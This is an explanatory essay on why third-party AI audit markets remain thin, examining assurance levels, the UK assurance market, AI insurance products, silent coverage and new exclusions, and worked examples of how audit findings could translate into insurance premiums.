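# Why Third-Party AI Audit Markets Stay Thin Without Common Pricing of Model Risk

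## AI audits, insurance and the measurement of model risk

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by an outside body that works from stated criteria and reaches a conclusion other people can rely on. It belongs to a wider set of services, assurance, which takes in testing, auditing and certification and exists to give outsiders grounds for trusting a system. Researchers and governments often recommend audits, and companies seldom buy them. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a report from a non-profit coalition, describes independent assurance as underutilized. At a workshop that the coalition co-hosted in Glasgow in 2026, 52% of attendees named low demand among the biggest gaps in the field. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, puts that down largely to a lack of market incentives.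 (Many people in the room work in assurance, so some allowance for interest is in order.)

Economists call a market thin when it has few trades, few repeat buyers and no comparable prices. A thin market can still have many sellers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, though third-party specialists are a fairly small part of the total.

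One explanation for the thin market in third-party AI audits is that there is no agreed way to translate audit findings into the monetary terms that insurers, customers and investors use. Without one, a company with an excellent audit may pay the same insurance premium as a company with none.

### What an audit delivers

In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) took the five elements of an assurance engagement from accountancy: three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a software firm wants to sell a customer-service chatbot to a bank. The firm is responsible for the chatbot, the auditor examines it, and the bank relies on the result. The subject might be whether the chatbot leaks account details, and the criteria might come from a published security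 standard. The bank receives a conclusion about how the chatbot measures up to that standard, but none of the five elements requires the auditor to estimate the financial losses the chatbot might cause.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. An audit can combine the two, and the kind they advocate requires deep access to non-public information. Most outside evaluators today have the same access as an ordinary user.

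Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the system is, so a dangerous system could receive a level 3 audit that reports serious problems. Level 1 is the best that current practice achieves. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons.

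A developer's own testers have the advantage of being able to see everything, but they also want to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink and pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside auditor escapes some of that pressure but is usually paid by the developer, an arrangement known in credit ratings as issuer-pays. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this pushes auditors towards leniency, since a developer can shop around for the most lenient one.

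Certification is narrower than auditing. In certification, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met a set standard. An audit may end in a certificate, but the certificate records very little of what the auditor learned. In accreditation, a national body checks that the certifiers and testers are competent.

An insurer must decide whether to carry a risk and on what terms. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, treat a certificate as a baseline that the insurer must supplement with its own investigation. They compare two certified AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision), one trading for a brokerage and the other summarising documents inside a law firm. Even if the model and its safeguards are identical, the likely claims differ greatly. The insurer also pays if it misjudges the risk, whereas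 an auditor, they argue, has no financial stake proportionate to it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, and so has an interest in the argument. Weil, a law professor, makes much the same argument.

### Three markets

Discussions of "the AI audit market" tend to run three markets together.

The potential customers for audits of frontier developers are the few companies whose general-purpose models are within about a year of the state of the art. Participation is voluntary, contracts are custom and confidential, and evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach even level 1.

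Assurance for companies that sell or deploy AI products has far more possible customers than assurance for model developers. These customers include legal-software firms that build on another company's model and hospitals that use AI products. They can buy bias audits, performance tests, compliance reviews and certificates. The two markets are connected because, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a downstream product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

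Insurance can cover a company's own losses, as when an AI agent deletes its database, and its legal liability when the agent harms somebody else. Much of this coverage is unintended, because it comes from older policies that never mention AI and charge nothing for the risk. This is called silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers can also cover AI losses explicitly, which is called affirmative coverage, or exclude them from the policy.

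The price explanation may not hold equally in all three. Insurers like to have many separate, similar customers, and downstream companies come close to fitting this description. There are too few frontier developers to fit it, and losses from their worst possible accidents would exceed what private insurers could pay.

### Two meanings of model risk

Here, model risk means the likelihood and size of losses caused by how an AI system behaves. For example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline later had to honour it, at a small loss.

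Bankers have long used "model risk" in a different sense. In SR 11-7, a US supervisory letter from 2011, the term meant the bad consequences that can follow when a bank acts on a model's wrong answers or misuses correct ones, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). For example, a bank whose formula underestimates how many borrowers will default lends too freely and loses money.

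The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the core idea and now refers to adverse *financial* consequences. It also narrows the definition of "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the parallel notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, explicitly states that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope. The guidance therefore gives a bank no scale for measuring the risk of an AI agent that deals with its customers. It is also not enforceable. The agencies plan to ask for comment on banks' use of AI.

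### The insurance vocabulary

Expected loss is how often a loss happens over a stated period and amount of use, multiplied by the average cost of a loss. If thieves take one bicycle in fifty each year and a bicycle costs $600 to replace, the expected loss is $12 per bicycle per year.

The premium is what the customer pays for cover. It has to exceed $12 because it must also cover the insurer's staff, profit and the risk of an unusually bad year. If the cyclist pays $18, the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums earned, is 12/18, or about 67%.

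Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what premium. For example, a home insurer might ask about the age of the roof and the distance to the river, then agree to cover fire but not flood.

Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk customers to buy insurance and low-risk customers to leave when the insurer cannot tell them apart. If an insurer offers a whole town dental insurance at one price, people with toothache sign up first. The price then rises, and more people with healthy teeth drop out. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) applies this to AI agents, in a case where every customer pays the same rate for a given agent product. Companies using agents for document processing and web tasks subsidise those using them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then leave the pool. These figures come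 from the paper's pricing framework, which covers only agents with well-defined jobs.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A person with full phone insurance may stop using a case. Insurers respond with deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of any claim.

AI losses may be harder to insure than bicycle thefts, which are mostly independent of one another and therefore easier to predict in total. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces many claims at once. A fault in a widely used model could do this, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that estimated the average loss correctly could still become insolvent if many claims arrived in the same week.

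### Certificate, grade and probability

Audit results come in several forms, and the form matters a great deal for pricing. Take the bank's chatbot again.

The bank might receive a certificate showing that the chatbot met a standard, but it would not learn by how much the chatbot exceeded that standard or how much damage the chatbot could still cause. Two certified products can have very different expected losses, as with the brokerage and the law firm.

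An audit might assign a grade, such as a B on a scale from A to E. The grade is ordinal, so it shows that a B is worse than an A but not whether the associated losses are a tenth higher or ten times higher. An insurer can price a grade once it has a record of past losses at that grade. Property insurers do something similar with fire protection, where a long-established schedule scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 and better scores bring lower premiums.

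Or the auditor might estimate that the chatbot makes a costly false promise in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, at an average cost of $300. That comes to 6 cents a conversation, or $60,000 a year for a bank with a million conversations. Only this form leads directly to a price, and it requires both the probability and the average cost. The estimate also needs to be calibrated, meaning that predicted frequencies match observed ones. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of such days.

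A common risk measure is a scale that different auditors, insurers and buyers use in the same way to compare model risk. It could be a probability, or a grade linked to a record of losses. One insurer's private scoring system is not a common measure, however good it is.

### The claim and what would refute it

In its strongest form the claim is that companies do not buy audits because the results change no price. The argument runs as follows.

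1. A voluntary audit costs money and staff time, exposes some trade secrets and may turn up something embarrassing. A company will buy one only if it expects to get more back.
2. Most of what it could get back depends on other people's prices: a lower premium, a better contract, cheaper capital.
3. Insurers, customers and investors will move those prices only if they can turn a finding into an expected loss and compare it with findings about other companies.
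4. No shared method for doing this exists.

Without a common method for pricing model risk, a company with a good audit result gets the same insurance terms as one with no audit, so careful companies don't buy audits. Developing that method would take records that pair audit findings with later losses, and such records are scarce while audits are scarce. Anyone who paid to assemble them would also help their competitors. Trout and colleagues describe pooled incident data and common rating schedules as essentially public goods, which individual insurers see little value in funding.

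Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, supply an investor's version. They treat the failure to measure and price AI risk as a market failure, and write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

where $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is its standard deviation (how widely the outcomes spread) and $\lambda$ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Put the expected return at $10 million, the spread at $4 million and $\lambda$ at 0.5, and the investment is worth $8 million. An audit that convinced the investor to halve the spread would raise that to $9 million without changing the expected return at all. The claim's proponents can accept every line of this. Their complaint is that nobody knows how to get from an audit report to a new value of $\sigma$.

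Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim, and step 3 is probably the most vulnerable to them. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They needed only a price at which they were willing to provide cover, and they set it high where evidence was thin. An insurer with its own measure of risk could already reward a good audit, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a $50 million liability product from AIUC tied to the company's own audit standard. But the product's price may not depend on the audit result. A better test would compare quotes for the same company with and without an audit. If the two quotes differ substantially at many insurers, each using its own method, audits can pay without a common measure.

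Step 2 could also fail. The CDEI expected that in most industries the main reason to buy assurance would be confidence that the system works, which is valuable to the buyer whatever anyone else charges. A hospital that refuses to shortlist unaudited suppliers needs only a pass or fail result. If demand jumped after a new law or purchasing rule while there was still no risk measure, the lack of one could hardly have been the main obstacle.

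It would be just as damaging to the argument if a common measure existed and insurers offered discounts based on it, but companies still didn't buy audits. They might want to protect their secrets, or the audit might cost more than it saves. A 20% discount on a $50,000 premium saves $10,000, which would not cover a $100,000 audit, however accurate the measure.

Finally, the lack of common pricing may not be what keeps audit markets thin. The trade association techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* describes a feedback loop in which good assurance lowers premiums and insurers' requirements increase the use of assurance. Partnership on AI also expects a virtuous circle eventually, but warns that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", since AI insurance needs many of the same things as AI assurance. If both depend on standards that don't yet exist, the thin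 audit market and the lack of a price for model risk may both be symptoms of immaturity, and pricing the risk would not by itself bring in buyers for audits.

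## Who buys AI audits and insurance in 2026

### What the British figures count

Most of the figures cited for the size of the AI assurance market are British and come from one study. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which describes the work in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. A report from Imperial College London dates the study to May 2024. DSIT published the results that November in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024).

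The 524 firms in the count are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 assurance specialists and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house, so nearly half build or use AI themselves. Suppliers also qualify by selling consulting, training or testing software, so a firm can be counted without ever having done an audit.

DSIT puts the market at £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what the firms produce minus what they buy from others. The 84 specialists account for £0.36 billion of that. Spending on third-party audits is probably a small part of these totals. For comparison, DSIT values Britain's mature cybersecurity assurance industry at nearly £4 billion.

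The UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the earlier figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion rather than making a new count. It also says the 2024 analysis found 161 "UK-based assurance firms", presumably on a narrower definition. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The 2025 roadmap raised that forecast to £18.8 billion, on the condition that barriers to AI adoption come down. DSIT wants this industry to grow, so its forecasts deserve more suspicion than its counts.

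According to the roadmap, certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. A buyer can therefore find an auditor with a certificate, but has no official check on whoever awarded it. Trout and colleagues cite the roadmap for a slightly different claim, that few if any AI assurance firms hold certifications from UKAS.

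### Who buys assurance

The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, according to DSIT. These industries were used to outside checks long before they used AI. Most buyers want to protect their reputation, and they are paying for assurance without waiting for an insurer to offer a discount, which is some evidence against the price explanation.

Other companies often don't know what they would be buying. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 94% were familiar with performance testing and compliance audits, but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT estimates that possible demand exceeds current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a range too wide to show much about the size of the gap.

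In Partnership on AI's research, Pratt lists four reasons why demand has stalled: unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance offers, worries about exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of emerging systems. The price of insurance is not on the list, although it could be part of the "market incentives" that Pratt finds lacking overall. Partnership on AI names regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand.

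At the Glasgow workshop, 46% of 76 respondents also picked legislation as a promising step, and 41% picked greater transparency through measures such as incident reporting. Fewer picked promoting insurance, and Pratt suggests that attendees may understand it less well or think it less effective. Legislation would also bring new customers to the assurance firms that took part.

Pratt also found that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. This matters for pricing because losses happen after deployment, and monitoring could connect an auditor's findings to what later went wrong.

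The UK government's roadmap lists four barriers on the supply side of the market: uncertain quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. Its remedies include an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These remedies may well improve auditors, but it is less clear that they would attract customers, except those who have held back because they doubt the quality of audits.

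Comparability is poor too. Larger providers tend to sell audits of a system's whole life cycle with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to sell more hands-off reviews of governance. A bank with a £20,000 quote for one and a £100,000 quote for the other would struggle to say which was better value. In DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a study by a forum of UK regulators, most providers said that universally accepted technical standards were important, along with accreditation against them. (The providers sell audits, and accreditation would help those who obtained it to win business.)

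### The insurance on sale

The market for affirmative AI insurance is young and has few sellers. The main account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The table combines its descriptions with launch dates from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*.

| Supplier | Launch | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | An AI model performing worse than an agreed threshold |
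| AXA XL | October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act, for companies with their own generative models |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability, for companies whose AI it has certified |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits against midsize and large companies that use generative AI |
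| CFC | June 2026 | Explicit AI cover inside seven existing product lines |

These products cover different things. With aiSure, the customer and Munich Re agree on a measure of accuracy in advance. If they set it at 95% for a tool that screens mortgage applications and accuracy falls to 90%, the policy pays without a lawsuit. Testudo's cover is triggered by a lawsuit. AXA XL's is an endorsement, an amendment to an existing policy, and it excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, as most companies do.

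Several sellers of AI insurance rely on other companies to cover the risk. Armilla, a managing general agent, designs and sells policies, while syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, pay the claims. AIUC's policies similarly rely on the insurer Beazley.

Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The often-quoted ceiling of "$25–50 million" appears to combine these two maximums. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the technology news site The Information, gives a wider range for standalone policies, from $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. At the low end, waiving the entire premium would save a customer less than an audit costs.

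A limit is the most an insurer will pay one customer, so it doesn't show how much cover businesses buy. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial". Its author, Joerg Proeve, advises insurers on emerging risks and has some interest in the problem looking unsolved, but nothing in the other accounts suggests a large market. More than 90% of corporate insurance buyers told the Geneva Association, the insurers' own think tank, that they need AI cover, so far more businesses seem to want it than buy it.

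According to Proeve, Armilla sets prices using more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before insuring it, and Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits. These methods have little in common. Armilla and AIUC also do the evaluations themselves, so a company can buy their insurance without hiring an independent auditor.

Ordinary technology liability policies with an AI endorsement are a much bigger market. Proeve reports that premiums for these policies depend on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and that the insurer does not assess the AI. A good audit would therefore not affect the premium.

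Some insurers are starting to ask more about AI. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters put structured questions about AI governance to applicants, and Proeve reports that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, added AI factors to its risk ratings in July 2026. In TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*, the broker Aon says that underwriters of directors' and officers' insurance are also looking harder at model testing and third-party controls. Aon has a commercial interest here, since it arranges insurance and advises companies on how to obtain it. Still, an audit could start to affect the price of insurance through these checks, even without a common measure of model risk.

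### Cover for the frontier developers

OpenAI has insurance for emerging AI risks, brokered by Aon. It covers up to $300 million, according to people familiar with the policy cited by the Financial Times on October 8, 2025. That is six times AIUC's maximum and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet to settle a copyright case. In mature insurance markets such as property, a single very large company can buy several billion dollars of cover.

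Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers are not willing to put enough capital at risk to cover AI providers such as OpenAI. He says they cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS considers insurers' ignorance of their customers' AI the most fundamental problem, and thinks solving it would make the others easier to solve. That is plausible for a hospital or a law firm, but less convincing for OpenAI, because better information would not remove the risk of one mistake causing many losses at once.

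OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives instead. A captive is a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for years. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects the major AI companies to use captives if insurers exclude catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for AIUC, objects that a captive isn't independent enough to act as a check on its owner, and would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly. A captive also makes an audit less valuable, because the company may have no outside insurer to show it to unless the captive passes on some of its risk.

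Contracts shift much of the risk from AI providers to their business customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a clinic pays $30,000 a year and a faulty answer leads to a $2 million injury claim, the clinic can recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI. Intellectual property claims are an exception, because the big providers indemnify customers against them. Customers therefore carry considerable risk that they could insure, but they seldom buy AI policies, perhaps partly because they think they are already covered.

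### Silent coverage

Existing insurance may well cover an AI loss, which can look like many older kinds of loss. If a law firm's chatbot invents a precedent, the client may claim for professional negligence. If fraudsters fake a video of the finance director and steal $1 million, the company may claim on its crime policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that insurers must ask whether AI caused the loss, was the tool, was the product that failed, or was just part of the background. Older policies seldom make this clear, and the dispute starts when somebody makes a claim. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds the problem in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' and officers' policies.

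Insurers do not know how much AI risk they hold. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and warned that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Underwriters collected little information on customers' use of AI and could not always tell whether a customer used it at all.

This makes the estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent rather surprising, since somebody must have measured the exposure or guessed. Trout and colleagues took the figure from an Aon fact sheet. They date the fact sheet to March 2026, but their bibliography says they consulted it on December 31, 2025, so one of the dates is probably wrong. Three of their co-authors are Aon employees. CSIS attributes the number to an AIUC report co-authored with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes the number look better supported than it is, because the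 report includes a disclaimer that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

AIUC sells affirmative cover and Aon arranges it, so both gain if companies and insurers worry about silent coverage. The "over 90%" figure also covers only AI agents, and it measures exposure rather than claims. Most of that exposure probably is silent, because there are so few affirmative policies, but the figure is best read as "nearly all".

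A company that believes its liability policy already covers its chatbot has little reason to buy a separate AI policy, and even less reason to pay an auditor in the hope of lowering its premium. Better measurement of model risk would not change this as long as this silent coverage lasts.

### The move to exclude AI

The law firm Fenwick thinks silent coverage, in which policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, is quickly ending. Much of the evidence concerns new exclusions from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording for American insurers. ISO's generative AI endorsements for commercial general liability policies, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, took effect on January 1, 2026. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or defames a person, and the endorsements let insurers exclude such claims when they arise from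 generative AI. If its insurer added the exclusion, a shop whose chatbot falsely called a customer a thief would have to pay for the lawsuit itself.

ISO's endorsements are optional. According to a law firm cited by PYMNTS, roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. The exclusion could therefore spread widely, but this figure doesn't measure how many policies already include it. Some insurers have gone beyond ISO. W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could leave the customer without cover. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI.

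State regulators must approve many such changes, and a commonly cited figure from an April 23, 2026 article in The Information is that they approved more than 80% of requests. CSIS presents this as a share of insurers' requests in general. PYMNTS, summarising the same article, ties it to requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. The narrower reading seems safer. On that reading, the figure is evidence of how regulators behave, but it doesn't measure the approval rate for the whole industry.

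An approved exclusion is not necessarily in use. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. AIG, which sought the option, has said it has no current plans to use it. CSIS says only that the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are normal.

A chart by Aon sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and only 13 as available. This seems to contradict the 90% estimate, but the chart gives every combination equal weight, however much money is at stake, and includes some that were never likely to be covered, such as patent infringement under a general liability policy. The chart can be accurate even if most of the exposure is in the few combinations where older policies might pay.

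Fear of lawsuits is behind much of insurers' retreat from AI coverage. Testudo's data show US lawsuits involving generative AI growing by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Testudo has an interest in that figure because it sells insurance against such lawsuits, but Wolfe Research separately estimates a similar rise of 140% in consumer AI suits, to about 800 in 2025. Brokers are less keen on a general retreat because they need coverage to sell. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

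### Which market is thin

The market for audits of frontier developers is thin. It has no going rate because there are so few customers and contracts are confidential. The 
market lacks buyers, and adding auditors would not create them. A common measure of model risk would probably not help much either, at least through insurance, because developers can buy far too little cover for a premium discount to matter.

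Assurance for downstream companies is harder to classify. Many firms sell it, and buyers spend a good deal, but much of the spending is on tools, training and advice, and the market for independent audits looks thin. Weak demand is the more pressing problem, since many companies do not know what an audit offers and few see a rule that requires one. Companies also lack a way to compare audits, which would probably matter more once they were shopping around. On the supply side, there are too few auditors whose quality a buyer can check.

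Silent insurance coverage of AI risk is widespread, but affirmative coverage is thin. Frontier developers cannot buy as much insurance as they need. For most other companies, the existing limits look adequate, since $25 million is large relative to the loss from a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy. Demand from these companies is weak, quite possibly because they expect older policies to pay. They also cannot compare prices from sellers such as Armilla and Testudo, because the sellers' methods differ too much.

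The exclusions should make this easier to judge. If insurers attach them widely at the next renewals, companies will lose cover they were getting free, and more of them will need AI policies. If the sellers of those policies still price by revenue and headcount instead of rewarding good audits, the price explanation will look much stronger.

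## How a risk measure turns an audit finding into a premium

To reward a good audit, an insurer has to turn a test result into an expected number of claims, the claims into dollars and the dollars into a premium. Each step needs its own evidence, and a mistake at one step carries through to the price.

### From test result to premium

Take a company whose customer-service system, A, handles 2 million conversations a year. An auditor runs 100,000 test conversations and finds ten costly mistakes, such as promising a refund that the company does not owe. The test result is one costly mistake per 10,000 conversations.

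The insurer needs the failure rate in real use, which may differ from the tested rate because customers ask stranger questions than testers do and the company may change the system after the test. Suppose the two rates are the same, so that A makes 200 errors a year.

Most errors cost the insurer nothing, because the customer doesn't notice or accepts an apology. If 1 error in 50 leads to a claim, A produces 4 claims a year. At $20,000 a claim, the expected annual loss is $80,000. The share of errors that lead to claims depends on the customers, the law and the policy wording as well as the software, so an auditor who examines only the software cannot supply it.

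The insurer may not pay the whole $20,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* writes the expected insured loss from one task by an AI agent as

$$L = p \, v \, (1-\rho) \, E[\min(\max(S-D,\,0),\,C)]$$

where $p$ is the probability of a claim, $v$ is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, $\rho$ is the share the customer keeps, $S$ is the size of the loss, $D$ is the deductible and $C$ is the policy limit. With a $15,000 deductible and no other reductions, a $20,000 loss costs the insurer only $5,000. A large deductible therefore shrinks the premium, and with it whatever a good audit could save.

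The insurer also has to consider its other policies. If it covers 1,000 systems like A and their claims are independent, it can expect about 4,000 claims a year, and the total will usually be within about 3% of that. But there may also be a 1-in-40 chance each year that a faulty update to a shared model causes 40 extra claims at every customer. On average, this adds $20 million to an expected $80 million, which justifies multiplying each customer's expected loss by 1.25. In a year when this happens, though, the insurer owes about $880 million.

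Trout and colleagues put the steps together in a schematic formula:

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. For A, severity is $20,000, probability is 1 in 500,000 per conversation, and exposure is 2 million conversations. Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to find the upper end of severity. They would estimate probability from tests under ordinary conditions until there are enough claims to count. They want to base exposure on measurements of actual AI use, perhaps from the model provider, because a company's revenue is a crude guide to how much work its AI does.

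The system factor covers features that seem to affect risk in ways that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the defences against malicious instructions hidden in a document. An insurer has to avoid giving a second discount here for a safeguard that already lowered the error rate in testing. The sector factor is there because a mistake in financial services tends to cost more than one in stock control.

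With system and sector factors of 1, an accumulation factor of 1.25 and 20% of the premium set aside for margin and expenses, A pays $125,000. This premium is about 1.6 times A's expected loss, but it may be too low. A thousand such premiums bring in $125 million, about a seventh of what the insurer owes in the bad year, so the insurer needs capital in reserve and investors will want a return on that capital. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover such costs. The multiplier is a modelling assumption, but it suggests how far the price of cover could rise above the average loss.

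Joerg Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes nearly the same chain, which runs from an AI signal to loss frequency and severity and then to a whole portfolio. Proeve has not seen anyone demonstrate it publicly.

### Two systems at one price

System B handles as many conversations as A but errs only once in 40,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
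| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Claims | 4 | 1 |
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| With accumulation factor of 1.25 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Premium | $125,000 | $31,250 |

If the insurer knows that half its applicants resemble A and half resemble B, but cannot tell which are which, it charges everyone the average, $78,125. B overpays by $46,875. An audit is therefore worth $46,875 a year to B if the insurer trusts it, and nothing otherwise.

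B may not stay, because $78,125 is a lot to pay for cover against an expected loss of $20,000. If B leaves and the price stays the same, the insurer collects $78,125 from A and expects to pay out $80,000 in claims, before expenses. It has to raise the price to $125,000, and no company like B will buy at that price.

B's departure also reduces what the audit is worth to B. Suppose B would pay at most $50,000 for cover. Without an audit it goes uninsured, and with one it pays $31,250 for cover it values at $50,000. The audit is then worth $18,750, still a good deal but much less than $46,875.

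*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares pricing methods on simulated customers. Pricing each customer and task separately, instead of charging a single rate, cuts the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the simulated losses follow the paper's own rules, since no settled claims histories for AI agents exist yet, so the small error shows little about how well the method would predict real claims.

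B's fair premium is 60% below the average price, but insurers in other fields have offered smaller discounts. Trout and colleagues report that premiums for nuclear plants differ by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and that companies with excellent cybersecurity get discounts of up to 25%. A 25% discount would save B about $19,500.

As long as both companies stay insured, the audit changes only how much each one pays, and their premiums total $156,250 with or without it. Safety improves if the higher premium leads A to lower its error rate. A has good reason to do so, because matching B's rate would save it $93,750 a year.

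### When few errors become claims

Now suppose only 1 error in 500 becomes a claim. A still errs four times as often as B, and the insurer can measure both error rates perfectly. But A's premium falls to $12,500 and B's to $3,125. The average premium is then about $7,800, so the audit is worth only about $4,700 a year to B.

The easiest audit prices to find are for certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Vanta's *How much does it cost to get ISO 42001 certified?* gives a typical fee of $7,000 to $20,000 for the first audit and $3,500 to $9,000 for each yearly follow-up. Over the certificate's three-year life, that averages $4,700 to $12,700 a year. Preparation costs at least another $13,000 and often much more.

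Vanta sells compliance software and calls its estimates anecdotal, but other vendors quote similar figures. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* puts first-audit fees at $5,000 to $25,000, citing the British standards body BSI, and total first-time costs at $15,000 to $60,000 for most small and mid-sized organisations. ISMS.online quotes £1,500 to £5,000 for a yearly follow-up.

At these prices, an audit easily pays for itself when it saves $46,875 a year. When it saves $4,700, B roughly breaks even on the cheapest typical audit fees and loses money once preparation costs are included. An ISO 42001 audit also checks how a company manages AI, not how often its chatbot makes mistakes. An audit that measured error rates precisely enough to tell A from B could well cost more. Even in 10,000 test conversations, A has a 37% chance of making no errors.

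An auditor that insurers trust may charge more for taking on liability. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), a study of recruitment AI in Japan, warns that auditors will turn down work if the fee doesn't match their potential liability. It also suggests that some companies would rather stop using recruitment AI than pay for a full external audit.

Demand for audits can therefore be thin even when everyone shares a perfect measure of risk, because insured losses are low. Insured losses can be low even when A does a lot of harm. If most of the people A misleads never claim, they bear their losses themselves and A's premium doesn't reflect them.

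### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how hidden quality can stop trade, and economists have studied markets like the one B leaves ever since. In Akerlof's example, owners of used cars know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so every car sells at the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers.

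At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer, so again nobody buys. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

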